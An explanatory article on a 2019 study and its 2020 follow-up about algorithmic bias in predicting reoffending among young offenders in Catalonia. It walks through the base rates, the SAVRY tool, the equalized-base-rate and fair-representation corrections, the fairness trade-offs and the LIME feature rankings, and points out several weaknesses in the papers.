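# Causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile recidivism prediction: the study by Miron, Tolan, Gómez and Castillo

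## What did the 2019 study find, and what did the follow-up set out to explain?

Recidivism prediction means estimating how likely a person who has served a sentence is to offend again. Justice systems in many countries use these estimates to plan treatment, supervision or release. Some estimates rely on a professional's structured judgment, others on statistical models fitted to past cases. In this field, algorithmic bias usually means that a method's mistakes affect one protected group more than another. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or nationality, on which a decision should not discriminate.

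In 2019 four researchers compared machine-learning models with professional assessment for predicting reoffending among young offenders in Catalonia. The better models were slightly more accurate, but their errors were spread much less evenly across groups. Among young people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly marked foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. A year later the same researchers published a follow-up study that tried to explain this disparity.

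*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) won the best paper award at that year's International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. Songül Tolan and Marius Miron, who contributed equally to the paper, both worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Their co-authors were Emilia Gómez, of the same centre and Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and Carlos Castillo, of Pompeu Fabra. The follow-up, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), appeared online in June 2020 and in the 2021 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The researchers knew of no justice system using machine learning of this kind on young offenders at the time, so both papers study what such a system would do.

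### The young people in the data

The records come from CEJFE, the Catalan government's centre for legal studies and training. CEJFE's *La reincidència en la justícia de menors* (2017) covered 4,753 young people who finished a penal measure, a mediation or another intervention in 2010, and followed them for an average of five and a half years, until 31 December 2015. They had committed their offences between 2002 and 2010, at ages 12 to 17. "Reoffending" here means a recorded rearrest by the end of 2015, which depends on policing as well as behaviour.

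Only 855 of the 4,753 people had a risk assessment on file, so the comparison uses only those 855. On average, they posed a higher risk of violence than the rest. Miron and colleagues describe the full group as "incarcerated", which is wrong for most of them. Even among the 855, about four in five were on probation or a similar measure, not in custody. The 2019 description of the group as having finished a sentence is accurate.

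Professionals made the assessments towards the end of the sentences, so the ratings did not influence the punishment. Release in 2010 did not depend on the ratings either. The study therefore avoids a problem found in bail research, where nobody can observe what people kept in jail would have done if released.

The groups had quite different base rates, meaning the share of each group's members who reoffend. The follow-up first considers these differences as a possible cause of the bias. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages that Tolan and colleagues published.

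| Group | People | Reoffended | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 747 | 299 | 40% |
| Women | 108 | 22 | 20% |
| Spaniards | 524 | 168 | 32% |
| Foreigners | 331 | 153 | 46% |
| Latin Americans (among the foreigners) | 155 | 69 | 45% |
| Maghrebis, from north-west Africa (among the foreigners) | 127 | 70 | 55% |

Some of these groups are small. The 20% for women represents 22 people. The authors left other Europeans and the remaining nationalities out of the subgroup analysis because each group had fewer than 50 people, so a few changed labels could swing the result.

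### Professional judgment and trained models

The assessment on file was SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. *Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, by Borum, Lodewijks and colleagues, describes it as a tool for structured professional judgment with adolescents aged roughly 12 to 18. The assessor rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high. These factors concern the young person's history, social setting or individual characteristics. History of violence, for example, is rated low for no earlier violent acts, moderate for one or two, and high for three or more. The assessor also notes whether each of six protective factors, such as good social support, is present, and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high rather than calculating it.

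The study uses SAVRY in two forms. "Expert" is the overall rating. "SAVRY Sum" converts the 24 risk ratings into points and adds them up, for a maximum of 48. The sum is a researchers' convention. SAVRY itself has no numerical values or cutoff scores, according to the distributor's page, Stoelting's *Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*. Borum and his co-authors designed SAVRY to assess the risk of violence, whereas the study counts rearrest in general, so it partly tests SAVRY on outcomes the instrument was not designed to predict.

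Childs (2014) notes that people in criminal justice have long disputed whether structured judgment or a numerical formula predicts better. Trained models are numerical formulas. Logistic regression, for instance, gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability of reoffending. Training sets the weights to best fit the outcomes of past cases. SAVRY Sum counts each risk factor equally regardless of the data, but if foreigners in the past cases reoffended more often, a trained model can give weight to nationality or anything that tends to go with it.

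Tolan and colleagues tried seven kinds of model on three sets of inputs. The first set held the SAVRY ratings, including the expert's final verdict. The second held demographics and criminal history, such as sex, nationality, age at the offence and number of earlier crimes. These are static features, which a person cannot change. SAVRY also has some static items, but most of its items are dynamic, describing circumstances that can change, such as substance use or rejection by peers. The third set combined the other two.

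For each test, the researchers divided the 855 people into ten groups and made predictions for each group using a model trained on the other nine. They repeated this 50 times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that control how the software splits the data and initialises the models. Each model outputs a probability, so they chose the cutoff for "high risk" that did best on a held-out part of the training data, giving equal weight to correctly identifying reoffenders and non-reoffenders. For Expert, only a final rating of "high" counted as a prediction of reoffending.

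### Measuring accuracy and unequal errors

The study measures accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on any cutoff, and it does not show who is affected by the errors.

The study uses two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom a method labels high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. Miron and colleagues treat the two separately because a false positive directly harms the young person, while a false negative may put the public at risk.

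In an invented example, 50 of 100 foreigners reoffend, as do 30 of 100 Spaniards. A model labels 20 of the 50 foreign non-reoffenders high risk, and 14 of the 70 Spanish ones, so the false positive rates are 40% and 20%. The disparity is one group's rate divided by the reference group's, here 40/20 = 2, so a foreigner who doesn't reoffend is twice as likely to be labeled high risk as a Spaniard who doesn't. The same model labels 10 of the 50 foreign reoffenders low risk, and 12 of the 30 Spanish ones. The false negative rates are therefore 20% and 40%, and the disparity is 0.5. Both disparities work against foreigners, who are wrongly labeled high risk more often and wrongly labeled low risk less often.

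A ratio of 1 means parity. Miron, Tolan, Gómez and Castillo treat anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable, a range they took from the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a risk tool for adult offenders in the United States. The range derives from American law and has no legal force in Catalonia, and they use it only as a guide to reading the results.

### The results of 2019

SAVRY Sum reached an AUC of 0.64 and Expert 0.66. The two best models, logistic regression and a small neural network, also scored 0.66 when trained on the SAVRY ratings alone. Both reached 0.70 when trained on demographics and criminal history instead, and logistic regression reached 0.71 with all of these inputs combined. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the best model ranks the reoffender higher 71 times in 100, compared with 66 for the expert's rating. The gain is modest, and not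 every algorithm achieved it. One that bases its predictions on the most similar past cases never exceeded 0.64, and one type of support vector machine was barely better than guessing.

The extra accuracy therefore came from the static features, as did much of the extra unfairness. The models showed more disparity by nationality than either form of SAVRY on every measure, and the gap widened when the researchers added demographics and criminal history to the inputs. The paper's headline figure is the near-doubling of false alarms for foreigners. The models trained on static features raised fewer false alarms about women than about men, but they missed women who reoffended more often than they missed men who did.

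SAVRY also showed some disparities. Expert, too, wrongly rated women high risk less often than men. Both Expert and SAVRY Sum raised more false alarms about Maghrebis than about Spaniards, although the gap was smaller for Latin Americans. For foreigners as a whole, SAVRY Sum's results were closer to those for Spaniards, which Tolan and colleagues attribute to its items. Foreigners averaged 16.3 points and Spaniards 15.3. Foreigners scored higher on delinquent friends and disrupted care in childhood, while Spaniards scored higher on attention problems and anger. Because the items were weighted equally, these differences largely cancelled out.

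The models trained on SAVRY ratings alone had neither sex nor nationality among their inputs, yet their disparity for Maghrebis still fell outside the acceptable band. This counted against the simplest explanation, that the models discriminated because they used nationality as an input. In *Machine Learning may lead to unfairness*, a joint blog post with Miron, Tolan says this result turned the researchers' attention from the features to the data itself. If 46% of the foreigners in a dataset reoffend and 32% of the Spaniards, a model will learn that whatever correlates with being foreign is important, and it will raise more false alarms about foreigners. In 2019 this was a plausible explanation, but the researchers had not yet tested it by changing the base rates.

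### Why the authors held back from a correction

Computer scientists had already published many methods for repairing such models. Tolan and colleagues discussed several of them but did not apply any. Their general objection was that the gap in base rates may itself result from years of structural discrimination, long before anyone recorded these data, and that equalizing the error rates would not change this.

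They also objected to specific remedies. Deleting sex and nationality from the inputs does little when other inputs correlate with them, and the SAVRY-only result had already shown a disparity for Maghrebis without either input. Setting a different cutoff for each group can even out the errors, but then some people who are likely to reoffend go without supervision, or some who are unlikely to reoffend undergo an intervention they do not need. They worried about the long-term effects of penalising a model during training for unequal results. If the adjusted model labels more people from a group with a high base rate as low risk, and those people receive no help and offend again, the group's record gets worse, and the next model is trained on that record.

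The study's own data support the objection about deleted inputs. The downward spiral argument comes from other people's theoretical work and was not tested on the Catalan data. But the authors' main objection, that adjusting a model without understanding what causes its disparity can create new discrimination, is a good reason to look for the cause first.

### What the follow-up adds

The 2020 paper examines two possible causes of the disparity, unequal base rates and inputs that reveal which group a person belongs to. It tests each by removing it, retraining the model, and measuring how much of the disparity goes away. The authors use two corrective methods to do this, but "for diagnostic purposes only", and they state that they do not recommend either as a remedy. One is their own resampling procedure, which equalizes base rates in the training data. The other is learning fair representations,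 an existing method that re-encodes the data to hide group membership.

The follow-up uses data on the same 855 people and a design close to the original. Miron and colleagues ran 20 random seeds instead of 50 and replaced one of the seven algorithms with a decision tree. They kept only the two error-rate disparities and dropped demographic parity, the first paper's measure of whether a method labels the same share of each group high risk, regardless of who reoffends.

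The follow-up also puts more emphasis on the difference between static and dynamic features. The researchers expected static features to correlate more strongly with sex and nationality, and so to produce more disparity. They were also concerned that juvenile justice is supposed to encourage young people to change, while a prediction based only on age, origin and past offences gives them no way to improve their score. They therefore used an approximation technique called LIME to rank the features that mattered most to each model, and ranked them again after each correction. Two corrections might reduce the disparity by similar amounts but leave the model dependent on quite different facts about a person, which error rates alone would not show.

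## Do unequal reoffending rates explain the disparity?

When 46% of one group reoffends and 32% of another, that difference alone can mathematically produce some inequality in a method's errors. Chouldechova (2017) worked out the relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, in response to a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had correctly reported that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend received a high-risk score nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that black and white defendants with a high-risk score reoffended about equally often.

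### How base rates constrain the errors

Northpointe's criterion is predictive parity. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and it holds when the PPV is the same in every group. Chouldechova's identity ties the PPV to the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

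This is only arithmetic, as an invented group of 100 people shows. Suppose 40 of them reoffend and a method misses a quarter of those, so it correctly flags 30. If the PPV is 60%, those 30 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the method flagged 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. The group has 60 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 20/60, or 33%. The formula gives the same answer: 40/60 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75.

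If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are identical, and the ratio of the groups' false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p). So if base rates differ, no method can equalize the PPV and both error rates at once unless it predicts perfectly.

Of the foreigners in the Catalan data, 153 reoffended and 178 did not, so their odds of reoffending were 0.86. Of the Spaniards, 168 reoffended and 356 did not, which gives odds of 0.47. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would therefore have to be 1.82 times as high for foreigners as for Spaniards. The same calculation gives 2.6 for men compared with women. Neither of the Catalan papers makes this comparison, though it needs only their published base rates. The disparities they observed are fairly close to these figures.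 In the 2019 paper, the false positive rate for foreigners was "almost twice" that for Spaniards, and in the follow-up it was three or four times as high for men as for women when logistic regression used static features.

The match is probably closer than it looks, because the models' false negative rates were not equal. The models missed foreign reoffenders less often than Spanish ones, which pushes the expected ratio above 1.82. They also missed female reoffenders more often than male ones, which pushes the expected ratio between men and women above 2.6. If a model missed 35% of male reoffenders and 55% of female ones, equal PPVs would require a ratio of 3.8. The disparities are thus roughly what a high-risk label with the same PPV in every group would produce. The researchers did not publish the models' PPVs, so it is impossible to tell whether they were equal.

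### Equalizing the base rates in the training data

The identity establishes that unequal base rates could produce a disparity of this size. To find out whether they did, Miron and colleagues retrained the models on data without the gap. Their procedure, equalized base rates (EBR), takes one trait at a time and leaves the reference group alone. The reference group is Spaniards for nationality and men for sex. For nationality it works like this:

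1. Compare the foreigners' base rate in the training data with the Spaniards' rate.
2. Because the foreigners' rate is higher, add copies of foreigners who did not reoffend until the two rates match. (Women's rate is lower than men's, so there the procedure copies women who did reoffend.)
3. Train the model on the enlarged data in the usual way.
4. Test it on the held-out people, whose records stay as they were.

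Applied to all 855 people, step 2 would add about 146 foreigners, and the 153 foreigners who reoffended would then be 32% of 477. Matching the men's rate of 40% would take about 35 extra women, for a total of 57 reoffenders among 143 women. The actual additions were about a fifth smaller because each model trained on only about four-fifths of the people.

The copies raise the number of foreign non-reoffenders from 178 to 324, a factor of 1.82, which is the same ratio as in Chouldechova's identity. For women who reoffended, the factor is 2.6. In effect, EBR multiplies these people's weight in training by the ratio of the two groups' odds of reoffending.

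The formula printed in the paper gives different numbers. It multiplies the group's size by the gap in base rates, which adds about 47 extra foreigners and lowers their rate only to 40%. Its sign is also reversed unless y, the outcome, stands for not reoffending. The surrounding text twice describes the base rates as equal afterwards, so the formula probably contains a notation error and isn't what the researchers ran.

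Later theory gives some support to the idea. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) concluded that, if the training itself stays unchanged, reweighting the training data can achieve equalized odds (both error rates the same in every group) only if base rates are equal in the weighted data. Logistic regression gives an intuition for this. If group membership is among the inputs, ordinary training makes the average predicted probability in each group match that group's base rate in the training data. Foreigners therefore get higher probabilities on average when the rates are 46% and 32%, but not when the rates are equal.

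Groups with equal averages can still have unequal errors, because the inputs may separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders better in one group than in the other. Yu and colleagues obtain a stronger guarantee by also balancing the outcomes so that half of each group reoffends. Then, if one group has a higher false positive rate, its false negative rate is higher by the same amount, at least on the training data and when errors are measured in predicted probability. EBR sets the reoffending rate at 32% or 40% instead, so it lacks even this guarantee.

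### What changed after the correction

EBR reduced the disparity by nationality on both error rates when the inputs included static features. Miron and colleagues describe the new levels as "presumably acceptable", meaning between 0.8 and 1.2. Part of the improvement came from a rise in the false positive rate for Spaniards and a fall in their false negative rate. This is probably because everyone shares one cutoff. EBR lowers the probabilities that a model assigns to foreigners, so the best overall cutoff also falls, and more Spaniards score above it. Miron and colleagues count these extra false positives as a harm.

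The corrections reduced accuracy only slightly, with the AUC falling by about 0.01 on average across models and inputs. Logistic regression on static features went from 0.72 to 0.71 after the correction for nationality and to 0.70 after the correction for sex. The linear support vector machine's AUC fell much more on the same features, from 0.69 to about 0.60.

The disparity between the sexes also shrank, but with static features the small neural network reversed it, giving more false alarms to women who did not reoffend than to men who did not. Miron and colleagues suspect the small number of women is the cause, and the worked example supports this. The 35 added cases are all repeats of the same 22 women, so anything unusual about those 22 counts for more.

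The gap between Maghrebis and Spaniards narrowed but stayed outside the acceptable range in every case. The neural network with static features now erred in favour of Latin Americans. Miron and colleagues take these results to confirm that equalizing a large group does not equalize the smaller groups within it.

EBR treated foreigners as a single group, so it copied records from all foreign non-reoffenders. If it drew the copies evenly from that group, the Maghrebis' reoffending rate in the training data would fall from 55% to only about 40%, still well above the Spaniards' 32%, while the Latin Americans' rate would fall from 45% to 31%, just below it. The errors moved in the same directions. The disparity that remained for Maghrebis is therefore weak evidence against base rates as a cause, because the procedure never equalized their base rate.

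When the models used only SAVRY features, EBR changed very little. Miron and colleagues take this as a limit on how much base rates can explain, and they attribute the remaining disparity to the way an algorithm combines the inputs with other characteristics of the data. But a model trained only on SAVRY features cannot directly lower its estimates for foreigners, because nationality is not among its inputs. The copied cases can affect it only to the extent that foreigners' ratings differ from Spaniards', and on the whole they hardly differ. The weak result may therefore reflect a limit of EBR rather than a small role for base rates. Consistent with this reading, nationality remained one of the most influential inputs after EBR in the models that included it.

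### How much of the disparity base rates explain

Miron and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the disparity by nationality comes from the difference in base rates. In their results they call this difference the "main cause", though not the only one. Later they write that equal base rates "partially explain" the disparity. The second wording is safer. Using EBR to remove the gap in base rates from the training data removes much of the disparity in some models, which is good evidence that the gap contributes. But the effect depends on the model's inputs and algorithm, so EBR cannot establish what share of the disparity the gap causes.

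Unequal base rates also do not produce a disparity in every method. SAVRY Sum scored the same young people, with the same base rates, and its error rates for foreigners and Spaniards were close to equal. Its weights are fixed rather than learned from past outcomes. Unequal base rates produce a disparity when a method learns from past outcomes and has inputs that let it pick up the difference between groups.

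### The cost of equal error rates

EBR changes only the training data. The people in the test still reoffend at 46% and 32%. By Chouldechova's identity, if the correction makes both error rates equal across groups, the PPVs must differ. The table shows this for a hypothetical but plausible method with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 35% in every group.

| Group | Base rate | Of those labelled high risk, share who reoffend | Of those labelled low risk, share who reoffend |
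|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 32% | 51% | 19% |
| Foreigners | 46% | 65% | 30% |
| Maghrebis | 55% | 73% | 38% |
| Men | 40% | 59% | 25% |
| Women | 20% | 36% | 11% |

This method is perfectly fair by the study's chosen measures. But a woman it labels high risk is much less likely to reoffend than a man with the same label, and only slightly more likely to reoffend than a foreigner it labels low risk.

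The follow-up does not report PPVs. In *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making*, Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020) argued that the same system can count as fair or unfair depending on the measure. They included PPV among the 13 measures they compared on the full Catalan dataset, but did not report it by nationality either.

The same arithmetic applies to SAVRY. If its error rates are about equal for foreigners and Spaniards, the people it labels high-risk must reoffend at different rates in the two groups. The average SAVRY totals support this, since foreigners scored only one point higher than Spaniards. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, and assuming a straight-line relation, each extra point went with about 1.3 percentage points more reoffending. The difference in scores therefore accounts for little more than one percentage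 point of the 14-point gap in reoffending rates, so foreigners reoffended considerably more often than Spaniards with the same SAVRY total.

A regression in the 2019 paper leads to a similar conclusion. Tolan and colleagues estimated how the probability of reoffending varied with each input while holding the others fixed, including all the SAVRY ratings and the criminal record. The estimated probability was 15 percentage points higher for Maghrebi juveniles, about 14 points higher for Latin Americans, and 20 points lower for girls. The margins of error are wide, but each of these differences was statistically significant. SAVRY's good results on error rates are linked to its poor fit to the groups' actual reoffending.

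### Which standard should apply

The case for equal error rates is strongest when a high-risk label leads to a penalty. Chouldechova illustrates this with a sentencing rule that gives everyone labelled low risk the minimum penalty and everyone labelled high risk the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties are 2 and 12 months and the false positive rates are 40% and 20%, people in the first group who would not reoffend serve two months more on average than their counterparts in the second. Because nobody in this comparison would reoffend, differences in conduct after release cannot justify the extra time.

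Chouldechova limits this argument to penalties. Some risk scores direct help to people who need it, and in those cases a high-risk label may be a benefit. SAVRY is closer to this use, since practitioners rely on it to choose treatment. If a label leads to useful support, the more serious mistake is to overlook someone who goes on to reoffend. The Catalan models made this mistake more often with Spaniards than with foreigners, so the same errors could then count as unfair to Spaniards.

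The rival standard is calibration, under which people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate in every group. If the score is a probability, that rate should equal the score. Calibration resembles predictive parity but applies to every score, not just to people above a cutoff. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for it in *On Fairness and Calibration*. If a score of 60% corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups, judges have an incentive to consider group membership when they read it. A Catalan professional who knew the figures above would have that incentive when using SAVRY.

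Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, base the argument on the purpose of a risk score, which is to estimate people's true risk. They call a score fair if it is about equally informative for every group. This requires similar calibration and a similar ability to tell reoffenders from non-reoffenders, which the AUC can measure. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every foreigner a 46% risk and every Spaniard a 32% risk would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

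They reject the requirement that reoffenders have the same distribution of scores in every group, and that non-reoffenders do too. Their counterexample has two groups with base rates of two-thirds and one-third and a model that assigns everyone their true risk. The model is calibrated and has the same AUC in both groups, but it fails the requirement. To meet it, the model would have to report inaccurate risks.

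Petersen and colleagues also correct a common reading of the impossibility theorems, which only rule out calibration and equal error rates for the same quantity. A score can be calibrated while labels derived from it have equal error rates. In the counterexample they give, a separate cutoff for each group would equalize the error rates. The labels would still lack predictive parity, and young people with identical scores would receive different labels depending on their nationality. Tolan and colleagues had already declined to use this kind of remedy.

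A compromise that keeps the scores calibrated is also unattractive. Pleiss and colleagues define the error rates by the average score, so that a non-reoffender with a score of 60% counts as 0.6 of a false positive. They prove that a calibrated system can then equalize one type of error between groups, or one weighted combination of the two types, but not both types separately. No method of doing this is better than choosing people at random from the group with the smaller errors and replacing their scores with the group's average. In Catalonia, this would mean ignoring the information on file about some young people, chosen at random. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, and suggest that it may be wiser to pursue either calibration or equal error rates, rather than both.

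Both standards also depend on how reoffending is recorded. If police arrest foreigners more readily than Spaniards for the same behaviour, the 46% figure is too high, and a score calibrated to rearrest will overstate foreigners' risk of reoffending. Equal error rates do not solve this, because some foreigners counted as correctly flagged reoffenders would not have been rearrested if they had been Spanish.

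## Do the input features explain the disparity?

Miron and colleagues also compared models trained on different inputs, since a trained model can learn the gap in base rates only through its inputs. They then used learning fair representations (LFR) to hide group membership and measured how much of the disparity remained.

### Three sets of inputs

The follow-up keeps the three sets of inputs from 2019 and calls them "SAVRY", "Non-SAVRY" (demographics and criminal history) and "All". The SAVRY set contains the ratings, several summary scores, and whether the young person was in custody or on probation when assessed, which is not a SAVRY rating. The Non-SAVRY set also includes the province of residence and the length of the sentence.

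The sets only roughly match the distinction between static and dynamic features, because ten of SAVRY's 24 risk items are historical, such as early violence and childhood mistreatment, and cannot be changed.

Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.68 with SAVRY features, 0.72 with Non-SAVRY features (demographics and criminal history) and 0.72 with both. The neural network reached 0.69, 0.71 and 0.72 on the same feature sets. Adding the SAVRY ratings to the Non-SAVRY features barely improved accuracy.

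The disparity in the models' errors was lowest with SAVRY features alone and generally highest with Non-SAVRY features. Adding SAVRY features to the Non-SAVRY ones reduced it.

This pattern fits the researchers' expectation that static features produce more disparity, but the comparison between the first two sets is flawed because only the Non-SAVRY set includes sex and nationality. A model trained on that set could show more disparity just because it can use these traits directly, even if age and criminal record were unrelated to nationality. A fair test of static features would use the Non-SAVRY set without sex and nationality, and the researchers report no such test. The combined set is better evidence, because it includes both traits and still produces less disparity than the Non-SAVRY set. The SAVRY ratings apparently give the model something else to rely on.

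### Why deleting sex and nationality is not enough

The SAVRY-only models disadvantage Maghrebis even without sex and nationality among their inputs, and the published averages suggest why. On a scale from 0 to 1, foreigners average 0.51 for delinquent friends and Spaniards 0.37, one of the two largest gaps by nationality among the 24 items. This item also separates reoffenders (0.53) from non-reoffenders (0.36) better than any other. Spaniards score higher on attention problems (0.26 against 0.17), but reoffenders and non-reoffenders differ much less on that item (0.26 against 0.20). SAVRY Sum weights all items equally, so these differences partly offset each other, but a model fitted to outcomes will tend to give delinquent friends more weight than attention problems.

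The expert's verdict is a second way the input features can lead to disparity in the predictions, because the verdict has its own disparity for Maghrebis. In the 2019 paper, Tolan and colleagues found that it was the only input with a statistically significant effect when logistic regression used SAVRY features alone.

The problem is worse with criminal records. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tested six inputs from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute (sex, age, adult convictions or charges before the current one, and three counts of juvenile charges) and found that all six were statistically related to race. Models that left race out still gave black and white defendants very different predictions.

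Johndrow and Lum then removed the racial information from the inputs instead. The simplest version of their method replaces each value according to the person's rank within their racial group. Someone with a longer record than 80% of their group receives the record length at the 80th percentile of all groups combined. The full version adjusts the inputs one after another, so that combinations of them do not reveal race either. The predictions for different races became nearly identical, and accuracy fell only slightly.

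### Hiding group membership with LFR

LFR pursues the same aim in a different way. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their closeness to a small number of prototypes, which are invented typical cases. If d is the distance between person x and prototype v, the probability of assigning the person to prototype k is:

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

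A person close to one prototype gets a high probability for it and low probabilities for the rest. The method chooses the prototypes by minimizing a weighted sum of three penalties:

- The first penalty grows when the two groups differ in their average probability for any prototype. If it reaches zero, the assignments reveal nothing about group membership.
- The second grows when the original data about a person cannot be rebuilt accurately from the prototypes.
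- The third grows when the prototypes predict the outcome badly.

The first penalty pulls against the other two, so the result depends on the weights that the user chooses.

EBR leaves people's features unchanged, so the features can still indicate who is foreign, while LFR transforms the features of everyone, including people in the test set.

LFR is also designed to produce demographic parity, the measure that the follow-up dropped, rather than equal error rates. For a weak predictor, a method that achieves one comes close to achieving the other. The hypothetical method in the previous section has equal error rates and labels 46% of foreigners and 41% of Spaniards high risk, a gap of five percentage points. Making those shares equal would change the error rates only slightly, which helps explain how LFR could reduce the disparity in error rates.

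LFR reduced the disparities about as much as EBR when the inputs combined demographics and criminal history. In some cases it also overcorrected, as EBR had, and produced more false positives among women than among men. With the combined inputs, LFR narrowed the gap between Spaniards and foreigners by raising the false positive rate for Spaniards, more than EBR did, without lowering it for foreigners.

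The cost in accuracy was much higher. On average the AUC fell by about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for EBR.

| Inputs | Correction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVRY | None | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Non-SAVRY | None | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Non-SAVRY | LFR for sex | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Non-SAVRY | LFR for nationality | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| All | None | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| All | LFR for sex | 0.65 | 0.65 |
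| All | LFR for nationality | 0.64 | 0.64 |

After LFR the models had therefore lost their advantage over SAVRY Sum (0.64) and Expert (0.66).

Miron and colleagues attribute the loss to LFR making the models rely on features that predict less well, but this cannot be the whole explanation. The combined set includes every SAVRY feature, and models trained on those features alone reached 0.68 and 0.69, well above the 0.64 and 0.65 that remained after LFR. LFR must have discarded useful information from the SAVRY ratings too, probably because it compressed dozens of features into a few prototypes. Johndrow and Lum's small loss in Florida also suggests that much of the loss here is specific to LFR, though the two datasets differ.

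It is also unclear how well LFR hid the groups. The usual check is to train a new model to predict the protected trait from the re-encoded data, which Miron and colleagues do not report doing. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran this check on eight methods, including LFR, using six datasets and automated searches for the best predictor. They concluded that many such methods have serious trouble removing information about the trait, even when their output looks fair at first.

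Miron, Tolan, Gómez and Castillo did not apply LFR to the SAVRY set, saying that it lacks the sex and nationality features LFR needs. But the dataset records both traits for all 855 people, so they could have used them only for the re-encoding. That experiment would have shown whether the disparity for Maghrebis in the SAVRY-only models comes from group information in the ratings.

### Which features the models relied on

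The researchers used LIME to see whether the corrected models used the same facts about people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain single predictions. The method makes many slightly altered versions of one person's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with versions closer to the original counting more. A feature's importance for that person is the size of its weight in the linear model.

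To rank the features for a whole model, Miron and colleagues add up each feature's weights over all the people and take the square root of the total. The original method adds absolute values, ignoring plus and minus signs. The formula in the 2020 paper omits the absolute values, but without them positive and negative weights would cancel out. A high score therefore means a feature moves predictions a lot, in either direction.

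The researchers averaged the scores over the 20 random seeds and published the ten highest for each model trained on the combined inputs. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Correction | Three highest scores | Range of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | Foreigner 243, sex 233, national group 222 | 160–243 |
| EBR for sex | Sex 210, foreigner 190, violent main offence 174 | 158–210 |
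| EBR for nationality | Foreigner 229, sex 219, national group 213 | 149–229 |
| LFR for sex | Positive attitude 123, family dynamics 122, antisocial behaviour 122 | 121–123 |
| LFR for nationality | Antisocial behaviour 124, interest in school or work 123, attention problems 123 | 122–124 |

Nationality and sex also ranked highest in the uncorrected neural network, with scores of 164 for "foreigner", 155 for sex and 137 for national group. The other seven features in the top ten scored between 120 and 124. One of them, the expert's verdict, was not a static feature.

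Sex and nationality still ranked highest after EBR. Miron and colleagues note that the trait whose base rates they had equalized became the most important feature, and they warn that a supposed remedy could make matters worse. The importance scores only weakly support this warning. In logistic regression, the score for sex fell from 233 to 210 after EBR for sex, and sex moved to first place only because the score for "foreigner" fell further. The scores also don't show whether a model uses nationality to raise or lower a foreigner's estimated risk.

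After LFR, the top ten features in both models all came from the SAVRY set. Miron and colleagues conclude that dynamic features outranked static ones. The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Sex and "foreigner" had scored far above 200 in logistic regression, but after LFR neither reached the top ten, where the lowest score was about 121. SAVRY features make up roughly seven in ten of the combined inputs, so they would fill all ten places in a list by chance only a few per cent of the time, and they filled them in all four lists.

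The order of the top ten features means little. In logistic regression, their scores range from about 121 to 124, with standard deviations of around 20 across seeds. The standard error of a 20-seed average would be 4 or 5 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place. The features' scores may rise and fall together from seed to seed, which would make the order more stable than these figures suggest, but a difference of two points in 120 would still be trivial. The paper doesn't report scores below tenth place, so some static features may have been almost as important.

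LFR may explain the near-tie. The features in these lists have their original names, so the models were probably trained on data rebuilt from the prototypes. In that case, every rebuilt feature is a blend of the same few prototypes, and a person's rebuilt "family dynamics" score depends on all their original data, possibly including their criminal record. The importance of that score is therefore not the importance of the professional's original rating.

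LIME's explanations also call for caution for more general reasons. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, show that rerunning LIME can change which features rank highest, because it samples its altered cases at random. They propose accepting a rank only when a statistical test confirms that the feature scores higher than those below it. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, note that LIME's simple linear model may not behave like the model it is supposed to explain.

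The two Catalan papers show how much the choice of method matters. In 2019, Tolan and colleagues ranked the inputs to a logistic regression by their coefficients. The year of the main offence came first, sex seventh, and the two nationality groups ninth and tenth. In the 2020 paper, which used LIME, nationality and sex ranked highest, and the year of the main offence was not in the top ten.

### Features a young person can change

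Miron and colleagues also object to static features because they give a young person no way to improve the score. This objection is unrelated to equal error rates. They call a justice system "coercive, rather than transforming" if its model relies only on what a person cannot change. Staff also cannot tell from such a score what to work on.

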